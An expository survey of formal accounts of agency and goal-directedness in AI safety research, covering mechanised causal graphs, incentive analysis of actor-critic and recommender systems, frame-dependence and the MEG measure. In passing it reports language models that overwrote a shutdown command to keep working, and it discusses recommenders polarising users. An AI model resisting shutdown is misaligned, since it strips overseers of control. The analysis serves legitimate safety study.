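The problem with an actor-critic system is how to divide it into parts, rather than whether it is an agent at all, as in the earlier cases. Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

The *actor* chooses an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the state determines a reward. The *critic* scores each available action by estimating the reward that action will bring. The actor's objective is to choose an action with a high score. The critic's objective is to match its score for the chosen action to the reward, and its utility is −(reward − score)².

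Suppose going left brings a reward of 2 and going right brings 5. The actor tries both during training, the critic learns to score them 2 and 5, and the actor learns to go right. If someone swaps the rewards, the critic learns to score them 5 and 2, and the actor learns to go left. In any ordinary sense, the system is trying to get the reward.

Kenton and colleagues represent it with these arrows:

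- Action → State → Reward
- Action → Score of chosen action
- Critic's scores → Score of chosen action
- Reward → Critic's accuracy
- Score of chosen action → Critic's accuracy

Unlike the earlier influence diagrams, this one lets an arrow leave a utility, since the actor is trained to raise the score of its chosen action. No arrow runs from the critic's scores to the action, because the critic shapes the actor's policy but its scores are not an input to each choice.

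Christiano's point was that someone could reasonably draw the actor as a chance variable. After all, it just follows the critic's advice. The diagram then has one agent, the critic, whose decision is the scores and whose utility is accuracy. The only chain from that decision to that utility is:

Critic's scores → Score of chosen action → Critic's accuracy

The state and the reward aren't on this chain, so by the graphical test there is no instrumental control incentive on either of them. An analyst using this test would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

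Kenton and colleagues fix this by running their algorithms on the system instead of guessing at the diagram. If the actions begin to affect the state differently, the critic changes its scores, so an arrow runs from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy. This arrow isn't terminal, because the critic would stop responding if the state no longer affected the reward. No such arrow runs to the actor's policy, because the state's mechanism affects the actor only through the critic. If an experimenter swaps the effects of left and right but forces the critic to keep scoring left 2 and right 5, the actor still goes right.

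One terminal edge runs from the mechanism for the chosen action's score to the actor's policy, and a second runs from the mechanism for accuracy to the critic's policy. The algorithms therefore find two agents with different utilities, and the actor's action is a decision.

This shows what was wrong with Christiano's diagram, but it doesn't supply the missing incentive. The test for instrumental control covers one agent making one decision, so it doesn't apply to the corrected diagram. Kenton and colleagues say someone would need to develop a version for several agents, which should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. Until then, one can use a coarser diagram with a single agent and the chain Action → State → Reward. The usual test then correctly finds that an instrumental control incentive on the state is possible.

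Leventov preferred a single agent even in the detailed diagram, with the action as its decision and the critic as part of the mechanism behind that decision. His version shows the whole system's aim, but choosing it requires already knowing that the actor and critic form one system.

In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano gave a more general form of the objection. In his example, one agent predicts the world, and another chooses whatever action gets the best prediction. He wanted to be able to say that the pair has an incentive to manipulate the world, but thought this would be hard to fit into the formalism. Everitt replied that incentives for several agents were meant to handle this case, and that he was fairly confident of finding a good account. In 2023, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* still described the extension to several agents as a hope. *Characterising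 Interventions in Causal Games* partly provided this extension in 2024, with a method for evaluating and changing the incentives in causal games.

### The recommender's hidden arrow

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks a separate model predicts the original user would make, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that the safety of this redesign depends on where the predictions come from, which the influence diagram doesn't show.

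Designers often build such a model by fitting it to past clicks, but some of those clicks came from people whose opinions had already shifted because of the posts they saw. The table shows how the recommender would score the posts under three kinds of reward, using the click numbers from the earlier example.

| Reward | Calm posts | Angry posts, if they polarise people | Angry posts, if they don't | Does polarisation change the best choice? |
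|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 10 | 14 | 9 | Yes |
| Predicted clicks, fitted to past clicks | 10 | 14 | 9 | Yes |
| Predicted clicks of the original user | 10 | 9 | 9 | No |

With a model fitted to past clicks, the redesigned recommender makes the same choices as the one it was supposed to replace. In the mechanised graph, the way people's opinions respond to posts affects how the model predicts clicks, which in turn affects the recommender's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how easily people are influenced, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

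That may be too strong. Once the model is fixed, the recommender gets a score of 14 for angry posts even when the current user cannot be polarised, so changing that user's mind would not raise its score. It shows angry posts because such posts changed earlier users' minds, and the harm to the current user may be the same either way.

Everitt and colleagues had warned against this, and Kenton and colleagues think Everitt's group probably had in mind a procedure like the one in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. But the warning was only in the text, and the same diagram fits both the safe system and the unsafe one, so readers can't tell from the diagram alone whether a system is safe.

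Kenton and colleagues say that this casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis and on several papers that used it, some of which Everitt co-wrote. They say one can trust the method only if no arrow runs into any mechanism other than a policy. In the recommender, an arrow runs into the mechanism for predicted clicks, so the condition fails. They think the condition will often hold elsewhere, because mechanisms are often independent of one another.

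Leventov thought the original diagram had already gone wrong by drawing the model of a user as an ordinary variable. He considered the model a mechanism because it describes how the user responds to things. He agreed that a fixed formula for predicting clicks would remove the troublesome arrow.

Kenton and colleagues' condition also matters for later work. *MONA* (2025) uses the original single-decision test to analyse a training method in which an AI system gets its reward one step at a time, including a reward for an overseer's approval. It proves that the system has no control incentive on later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does. But if the overseer learned what to approve by watching how similar actions turned out, an arrow would run from the mechanisms for later states to the mechanism for approval. Under the condition, the proof from the graph would then not be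 enough to rule out a control incentive.

### Shared goals and roundabout influence

Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of system for which their algorithms give the wrong diagram. Both violate the first assumption of Theorem 1, that agents are separate from one another and every decision has a causal path to its own agent's utility.

The first is an *assistance game*, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot take turns acting and share the same utility. The human knows what they want, but the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns decisions to the same agent whenever terminal edges connect them. Terminal edges run from the shared utility to all four decisions, so Algorithm 2 identifies the human and the robot as a single agent.

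The same would happen to two cafés whose separate owners each cared only about the combined profit. The algorithms could not tell them from one owner with two cafés. This is harmless for some purposes, since a team whose members want exactly the same thing behaves much like one agent, but it is a serious mistake in an assistance game, where the aim is to study how a robot should defer to a human who knows something it doesn't.

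Kenton and colleagues suggest a possible fix based on memory. If one agent makes several decisions and remembers enough about the earlier ones, its policies for those decisions shouldn't depend on each other in a loop. A loop could therefore be a sign that the algorithm has merged two agents.

The other failure involves an agent whose action can't affect its own utility, although its *policy* can. Suppose a thief gains 10 by robbing a shop and loses 50 if the owner prosecutes. The owner loses 10 in a theft, whether or not they prosecute. But if the thief knows that the owner always prosecutes, he won't steal, and the owner is 10 better off.

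In the graph, prosecution affects the thief's utility and theft affects the owner's utility, but no chain of arrows runs from prosecution to the owner's utility. The only route is through the mechanisms:

Owner's policy → Thief's policy → Theft → Owner's utility

The algorithms miss this route because the experimenter holds the thief's policy fixed while testing the owner's. Every policy is then equally good for the owner, and under the assumptions of Theorem 1 the owner has no reason to switch. The algorithms label both prosecution and the owner's utility as chance variables, so the diagram no longer shows the owner as an agent.

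Most people would say that an owner who prosecutes to deter thieves is acting for a reason. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use the influence of their policies in this way, and how to change Algorithm 2 to find them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* is relevant because theories of rational choice differ on whether an agent should consider the effects of its policy as well as those of its action. Agents that follow different theories will have different incentives in the same situation, and the existing incentive analysis covers only agents that consider what their actions cause.

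## Whether agency depends on the choice of variables

Anyone running these algorithms on a system must first choose which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues concede that "decision", "utility" and "chance" have meaning only relative to that choice, which they call a frame. If a model leaves out an agent's utility but includes the variables that directly cause it, the algorithms will label those causes as utilities. If it leaves out a decision, they will label the decision's direct effects as decisions. In the published abstract, they describe the algorithm as finding agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

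### A thermometer in three models

Their example has a designer who draws a blueprint, a workshop that builds a thermometer from it, and a reading that is either correct or not:

Blueprint → Thermometer → Correct reading

Suppose the mercury rises 2 millimetres for each degree Celsius. The designer writes "2" for the gap between the marks, and the workshop reads the figure in millimetres. If the workshop read it in centimetres, the designer would write "0.2". If people measured temperature in Fahrenheit, whose degrees are five-ninths as large, the designer would write "1.1".

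In a model with all three variables, the designer's policy responds to both the workshop's convention and the temperature scale. To see which arrow is terminal, an experimenter can fix whether the reading is correct, regardless of the thermometer. The designer then has no reason to care how the workshop reads the figure, so only the arrow from the temperature scale is terminal.

If a modeller leaves out the reading, the thermometer has no children in the model, so there is nothing to cut. The designer still responds to the workshop's convention, so the arrow from the convention counts as terminal and the thermometer looks like the utility, even though the designer wants it only for its readings.

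If the modeller instead leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer looks like a decision, because the workshop would make a different thermometer if the temperature scale changed.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |

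Kenton and colleagues think these results are compatible. In the full model, the thermometer's mechanism is how the workshop turns a blueprint into a thermometer, while in the model without a blueprint, it is just what kind of thermometer gets built. Each result also fits something people might say, such as that the designer chose a blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer.

The labels can mislead, though, when it matters whether a system wants something for its own sake. For example, some language models overwrote a shutdown command partway through a series of maths problems. If one of them did so only to finish the problems, an investigator who models just its commands and whether it keeps running will still label staying on as its utility. If the investigator adds a variable for solved problems, staying on becomes a chance variable. A utility label means only that the causal model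 contains no downstream variable that the system is pursuing.

Kenton and colleagues also advise that a variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and that no variable's value should rule out a value of another. All three thermometer models can meet these conditions, so the advice excludes some choices of variables but doesn't determine which of the three models to use.

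In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Zachary Kenton said he expected that using fewer, coarser variables could change the number of agents and the labels, but not whether there was an agent at all. He had no results on this, and the preprint is more cautious. His expectation fails if a model leaves out everything that a decision affects. Suppose Mr Jones can't see the rain, and a model contains only the rain and his sprinkler. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, he does best to water every day. If it rains on 90 per cent of days, never watering is worth 0.90 and always watering 0.80, so he would stop. His policy responds to the climate, but because the sprinkler has no children in this model, his policy still responds after the experimenter has made every possible cut. By the second condition for a terminal edge, he is like the odometer, which adapts for no further purpose.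 The model identifies him as an agent only if it includes the grass or something else that connects the sprinkler to his utility.

### Where does one round end?

Ryan Carey went further, objecting that a physical system doesn't come already divided into policies and other variables. Two people could agree on everything measurable about an ant and still disagree about which part of it is a policy. Carey also asked which causes of a policy count as representing the effects of the agent's actions, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle has to be to count. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that there is no full procedure for identifying agents.

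Specialists have sorted the variables differently. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied systems whose actions a human can override, and drew the system's policy as an ordinary decision with an arrow into it from the override. Kenton and colleagues, Everitt among them, redrew the policy as a mechanism because the earlier diagram could suggest that the system sees each override before it acts. Roman Leventov, in his comments on Kenton and colleagues' post, took this as a sign that the division is arbitrary. However, the two diagrams predict different behaviour when the human unexpectedly overrides the system, so in this case an experiment could show which was right.

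Everitt replied to Carey that repeated play produces the division, as in the fruit-machine derivation. This deals with the question about accurate beliefs, since the test depends only on whether the gambler's choices change. But this approach requires knowing what counts as a round.

Suppose one machine pays out on 80 per cent of plays and another on 20 per cent. A gambler starts on a machine chosen at random, then follows a fixed rule: stay after a win, switch after a loss. In the long run, the gambler plays the better machine 80 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the odds, the gambler comes to favour the other machine.

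- If each *play* is a round, the policy is how often the gambler chooses each machine. This responds to the odds. If the machines paid out equally often, the gambler would divide the plays evenly whatever the rate, so the arrow is terminal and the algorithms find an agent.
- If each *day* of play is a round, the policy is the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss". The rule is the same whatever the odds, so the algorithms find no agent.

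The gambler is the same in both analyses. The same problem arose with the frozen language model, because one can treat what it learns from its context either as a change of policy or as part of a fixed policy.

Everitt's reply therefore works when the situation itself separates one round from the next, as when an engineer resets a maze and wipes the program's memory. A person's life has no such resets, so the modeller has to choose where each round begins and ends.

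In a footnote to *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the line could also be drawn by level of detail, with an object-level variable being more detailed than its mechanism. For example, a full record of the gambler's plays shows how often each machine was chosen, but the frequencies alone aren't enough to reconstruct the record. This doesn't settle where to draw the line either, because a day's totals are less detailed than single plays but more detailed than a year's totals.

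### One mouse, two drawings

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 definition, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped to write a sharper form of the objection. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe a mouse that sees whether some cheese is on its left or its right and walks towards it. One can draw this with three ordinary variables:

- Cheese's side → Mouse's direction
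- Cheese's side → Cheese found
- Mouse's direction → Cheese found

This drawing contains no mechanism variables, so the 2022 algorithms find no agent. But the cheese's side also determines how the mouse's direction affects whether it finds the cheese, which is what a mechanism does. If we redraw the cheese's side as a mechanism and the mouse's response to it as a policy, the algorithms do find an agent. MacDermott and colleagues say that the two drawings are essentially the same causal model, and that the 2022 definition never specified what makes a variable a mechanism.

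A defender of the definition could reply that the first drawing is unfinished, because every variable should have a mechanism. If we add the missing mechanisms, the mouse's policy becomes "go where the cheese seems to be", and testing it requires a different experiment, such as using a mirror to make the cheese appear on the wrong side. A mouse that walks towards the sight of cheese by reflex would go the wrong way every time, while a mouse that could learn would eventually go the other way. In the second drawing, the experimenter only has to move the cheese, and both mice pass the test.

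This reply shows that the two drawings require different experiments, each with a definite result. But neither the reply nor the 2022 definition specifies which experiment decides whether the mouse is an agent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their measure, MEG, without mechanism variables, though they acknowledge that it still depends heavily on the choice of variables.

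### Four premises for frame-dependence

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues make the much broader claim that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. Fifteen of the paper's 16 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Jonathan Richens, who had also worked on *Discovering Agents*. Abel and colleagues divide a 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions and argue that each one depends on a choice.

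1. *Individuality.* An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is.
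2. *Source of action.* An agent originates its own actions, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall doesn't when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Citing Kenton and colleagues, they claim that some systems contain an agent under one plausible choice of variables and not under another.
3. *Normativity.* An agent has goals, but anything with outputs behaves *as if* it had some goal. A broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals takes a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
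4. *Adaptivity.* An agent adjusts what it does in response to its inputs. A fixed policy looks adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts. An earlier paper by Abel and others proved that every policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes one treats as meaningful.

Since a system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, they conclude that agency depends on the frame too.

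The premise about individuality does the least to support the claim that agency is a matter of perspective. A man weighs more with his stick than without it, but that doesn't make weight a matter of perspective, because we are weighing two different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone.

The thermometer example doesn't fully support their premise about the source of action, because the labels change but every model still contains an agent. The redrawn mouse example supports it better, as does the Mr Jones example with the grass left out, although that model arguably omits the evidence of an agent rather than showing that there is none.

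The premise about goals repeats the triviality objection, which is strongest when we can only observe a system. Abel and colleagues themselves note that behaviour does not determine the reward "without intervention". The broken thermostat would stay stuck on 20 degrees whatever effect that had on the room, so Kenton and colleagues' test can exclude it. Abel and colleagues could answer that preferring this test to others is part of the frame. But then "frame" includes the definition of an agent as well as the choice of variables, and nearly every concept is frame-dependent in that sense. For example, whether a hill is a mountain depends on how high we require a mountain to be.

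I don't think appealing to adaptivity solves the problem, because the gambler at the fruit machines is clearly adaptive.

 Whether the gambler adapts to the odds depends entirely on what counts as a round, and no experiment on the gambler will settle that.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that every system changes status between frames, because the premises about action and adaptivity cover only *some* or *many* systems. A measurement can require a frame and still give the same answer in every sensible one. It is hard to think of variables that would make the rock in the drainpipe adapt to the width of the pipe, for example. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. If some principles are better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary. They suggest that Dennett's test of usefulness could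 become such a principle, and acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

### After 2025

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but later papers take different positions on the same question. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) makes the frame explicit. Its definition of an agent requires the modeller to specify:

- what counts as outside the agent;
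- which large-scale patterns count as objects;
- how far ahead to look for the difference that the agent makes;
- how long an object must remain stable, and what policy maintains it.

The paper argues that these choices are part of specifying the system, so their influence is not an arbitrary observer effect. It adds that its comparisons hold only between cases with the same choices.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also draws on the 2009 definition, and grants that judgments about agency can vary with the level of agency an observer has in mind. But it prefers "agent determinism" to the intentional stance. Agent determinism tries to explain how an agent initiates its actions.

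In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further than Abel and colleagues, arguing that agency is a status that emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer and the legal setting, not a property that anyone can locate in an individual or measure. They add that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from developers to the models.

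Whether something is an agent can depend on the choice of variables without depending on the observer. Once people agree on the variables, how to measure and change each one, and which ones are mechanisms, the experiment should give the same result whoever runs it. This counts against the forum commenter's view that optimisers exist only in people's minds. Anyone who thinks that bubbles in boiling water are agents has to say what the bubbles would do differently if their growth had different effects. Filan's view that agency is a mechanical fact about a system also needs qualifying, because the fact depends on how someone has divided the system into variables.

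Frame-relativity therefore answers the forum question for people who already agree on that division. It mostly restates the question for Filan's programmer, who has a trained network and wants to know whether it contains an optimiser. The programmer can test a proposed set of decisions and mechanisms, but the definition gives no method for finding such a set among millions of weights.

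## Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Under the 2022 definition, a system either is an agent or isn't. But a mouse that finds its cheese nine times in ten seems more goal-directed than one that finds it six times in ten, and two groups of researchers have tried to measure the difference. Both started from Dennett's idea that a system has goals if assuming that it has them helps predict its behavior.

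### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* explanation maps inputs straight to outputs, such as "if the room is cold, start heating". An *agent* explanation names a goal, such as "keep the room at 20 degrees", and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. For a thermostat, the two are about equally simple. For a falling stone, the device explanation is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For the neural network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, the agent explanation is better, because "it wants to win at Go" is very short, while a mechanical description is a huge list of weights.

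The test uses Bayes' rule. An observer starts with even odds on the two kinds of explanation, then updates them according to how probable each makes the observed behaviour. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations were rules that chose the next move from the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. The agent explanations each named a balloon as the goal and allowed for some wrong moves. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigned to the path, so lower numbers are better.

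| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference was 6.85, which makes an agent about 940 times as probable as a device. The clumsy 66-step route still counted as an agent's. The triangle that switched goals counted as an agent only because the agent explanation allowed for such changes. Without them, the agent score was 92.1, and the device explanation scored better.

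The random walk shows a weakness of comparing only two explanations. The test gave the walk a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. The result for the wall-follower also depended on the list of goals, which didn't include avoiding walls.

In a more general version of the test, each explanation's starting probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. The difficulty is that "run a planner with this goal" is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. Every agent explanation therefore has an equivalent device explanation, which is longer only by the fixed number of bits needed to describe the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggested also lowering the starting probability of explanations that take longer to compute, but the test might then favor agent explanations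 too easily, because it wouldn't count the time spent planning. To correct for this, they proposed counting the length of the goal twice for agent explanations. They accepted that the resulting probability is subjective.

Kenton and colleagues' two objections also apply to the test. It can't compress a single choice between left and right, and it may count the rock in the drainpipe as an agent. The second problem gets worse the more closely the rock fits the pipe, because giving the rock's width to a tenth of a millimetre takes several digits, while "whatever fits the pipe" takes none once the pipe is known.

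### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares the goal explanation with random guessing instead of with a device. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. With natural logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right equally often and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis is that the mouse is trying to get the cheese, so its utility is 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The calculation has three steps.

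1. *For each attainable expected utility, find the most random policy that achieves it.* This mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse could also get 0.6 by always going to cheese on the right and going to cheese on the left 60 per cent of the time, but that policy has an average entropy of only 0.34. The most random policy goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time on both sides. Other expected utilities, from −1 to 1, each have a most random policy of the same form.

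2. *Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse.* The score for a prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. Predicting that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting 0.7 scores −0.53 and predicting 0.9 scores −0.54, so 0.8 is best.

3. *Subtract the score of random guessing.* A guess of one half always scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

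A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. For a policy π and utility function U, the definition is

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n) ) ],

where π′ ranges over the most random policies from step 1, the sum runs over the decisions D, and *n* is the number of options at each decision. The average is over situations and actions that arise when the system follows π.

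Step 1 includes every level of competence so that a system can count as goal-directed without being optimal. It uses the most random policy at each level so that the hypothesis assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence.

| Chance of going to the cheese | Expected utility | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
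| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |

MEG is best read as the amount of evidence each run provides. Suppose the 80 per cent mouse goes to the cheese on 16 of 20 runs. The evidence adds up to 20 × 0.19, or about 3.9, which makes the cheese hypothesis about 47 times as probable as random movement if the two were equally probable beforehand. Twenty runs of the perfect mouse would favour the cheese hypothesis by about a million to one.

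A low score can reflect poor ability as well as weak motivation. The 80 per cent mouse might always follow its sense of smell, which is wrong one time in five. If the causal model includes what the mouse smells, the mouse always makes the best choice given that information, and its MEG rises to 0.69. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates ability from motivation by estimating what a language model can do and then checking how fully it uses those abilities on a task.

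### What the theorems guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG has three properties.

*It doesn't depend on the units of utility.* Multiplying a utility function by any number except 0, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. A simpler method would fix in advance how strongly the mouse responds to differences in utility. Doubling the value of cheese would then make the method predict a stronger preference for cheese, which would improve the prediction score for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018 but worsen it for the 80 per cent mouse from −0.53 to −0.82. MEG avoids this by choosing the response strength that best fits the mouse's behaviour.

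*The score has a minimum and a maximum.* Acting at random scores 0. The maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of moves available at each, and a policy reaches it if no other policy is optimal. If two of four moves are tied for best and a robot always makes the same one, it scores 0.69 instead of 1.39, because the other would have served the goal equally well. The maximum grows with the number of decisions and available moves. Ten choices among four moves allow a score of up to 13.9, so a robot that scores 5 in a large maze isn't necessarily more goal-directed than a mouse that scores 0.69.

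*Goal-directedness is zero for anything the system can't influence.* If no chain of arrows runs from the decision to utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is random guessing, so its improvement over random guessing is zero.

Another theorem concerns means to an end. An agent that wants some outcome has a reason to influence whatever leads to it, but may not look goal-directed towards each step on the way. The perfect mouse ends up on each side half the time, so its MEG towards its *position* alone is 0. Its MEG towards its position and the cheese's side together is 0.69, the same as towards the cheese.

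By the theorem, this must happen when a set of variables S blocks every path between the decisions and a target T, in the sense of d-separation. The system's MEG towards S is then at least as high as its MEG towards T. The proof turns any utility function over T into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility that follows from it. For example, if reaching the right square yields edible cheese nine times in ten, being there has 0.9 times the utility of the cheese. The two utility functions then rank all policies the same way.

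MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate targets *pseudo-terminal goals*. An investigator who suspects that a system has a plan for next week can look for evidence in what it tries to bring about tomorrow, if the variables for tomorrow include everything through which its actions could affect next week. This also means that a high score doesn't show whether the system pursues something for its own sake. The terminal edges of the 2022 definition are meant to draw that distinction, though only relative to the variables in the model.

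### Experiments on a cliff

The mouse makes only one choice, but longer tasks need an algorithm. For the most random policies in a Markov decision process, a single number, β, sets how strongly they favour better actions over worse ones. At β = 0 the policy is random, at large positive values it is nearly optimal, and at large negative values it nearly always chooses the worst action. The algorithm starts with some β, works out the corresponding policy and compares its expected utility with that of the system under study. It raises β if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. The best predictor is the policy whose expected utility matches the system's.

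MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The program starts in the top left corner and its task is to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing it one square further up than its chosen move would take it. It earns 10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" measures MEG in two ways. *Known-utility* MEG uses the program's actual reward function. *Unknown-utility* MEG uses a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that makes the program look most goal-directed. One experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured MEG for an optimal policy at each size.

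| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall in the known-utility score by saying that more policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence of trying. However, the fall appears to be only a tendency, since the score rises again at four squares. That rise isn't noise from the neural network, because the known-utility calculation doesn't use the network.

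The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits its behaviour better than the real reward does. In the first row, the search averaged 34.3, but a perfect search with a flexible enough network should have scored at least 37.8, because the real reward depends only on the square. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck and that its result is only a lower bound.

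In the other experiment they made the program choose at random some of the time.

| Rate of random choice | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. But the known-utility score is only 2.4 for a program that follows the optimal policy nine times in ten, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy with one goal square. A likely reason is that MEG models an imperfect agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This program is as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else, so the hypothesis that it is trying to earn the reward predicts its behaviour badly. An investigator who found a score of 2.4 could easily underestimate how much of the program's behaviour served its goal.

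### Leaving out the system's own actions

The triviality objection to searching over utility functions is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues answer it by letting utility depend only on chosen *target variables*, which normally exclude the system's own actions. The table compares a mouse that always goes to the cheese with one that always goes right.

| Target variables | Always goes to the cheese | Always goes right |
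|---|---|---|
| Whether it gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Which way it goes | 0 | 0.69 |
| Which way it goes and where the cheese is | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With the cheese as the target, the second mouse scores zero because no utility function over cheese explains why it goes right, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. In the last row, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score because, as in Shah's construction, one can always write a utility function that rewards each action in the situation where the mouse takes it.

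The answer works as long as the target variables leave out the actions, but leaving them out has drawbacks. One is that some goals are about actions. A dancer who wants to perform the right steps, whatever the effect on anyone else, would score badly on targets that exclude the steps. Language models pose a similar problem. Their actions are the text they produce, and MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring goal-directedness towards that text wouldn't be very insightful. One has to measure it towards something the text affects, such as whether a program runs or what a user decides.

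Dropping the actions may not be enough either. On a dry floor, a mouse's final position shows which way it went, so using position as the target gives the same scores as using direction. The analyst can't always remove such records of the action. If the mouse obeys a spoken command to go left or right, its position alone gives a score of 0, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend adding the instruction to the targets for systems of this kind. But position and instruction together give the maximum score to any fixed response to the command, including always doing the opposite.

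They mention that penalising complicated utility functions would also avoid triviality. Orseau and colleagues did this in one version of their test, which penalised longer goals. A penalty would allow goals about actions, but someone would have to choose a language for measuring complexity. MEG instead requires a choice of variables, which is usually easier to inspect and argue about.

### What a high or low score can miss

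A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time gets the same score, 0.19, as one that seeks it equally often, because by the first theorem multiplying a utility function by −1 doesn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and that a mouse that consistently misses the cheese isn't doing so by accident. They also offer a signed version, which is negative for a policy that does worse than random. Someone checking whether an AI system serves its users would need the signed version, because the unsigned score doesn't distinguish a system that reliably helps them from one that reliably thwarts them.

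MEG also shares a weakness with the test in *Agents and Devices*. Suppose a rock of any of ten sizes could have landed in a drainpipe, but only one size would have blocked it. If we treat the rock's size as a decision and stopping the water as its goal, the size that blocks the pipe is the only optimal choice, and the rock gets the highest possible score, ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

The 2022 definition excludes the rock because of what would have happened in a wider pipe. The same idea would let MEG exclude it too. If an experimenter used ten pipes, each matching a different size of rock, and put the same rock into all of them, it would fit one time in ten, as often as a rock chosen at random, so its score would be 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under interventions in this way but leave it for future work.

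Until someone does, the score covers only the situations the system actually meets. In the training mazes with red doors, for example, the network would score equally well for either goal. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ at the start. Two robots might follow the same rules in every room, except that one turns left at the entrance and the other turns right. If those rules produce purposeful behavior in the rooms on the left and aimless behavior in the rooms on the right, only the first robot will look goal-directed.

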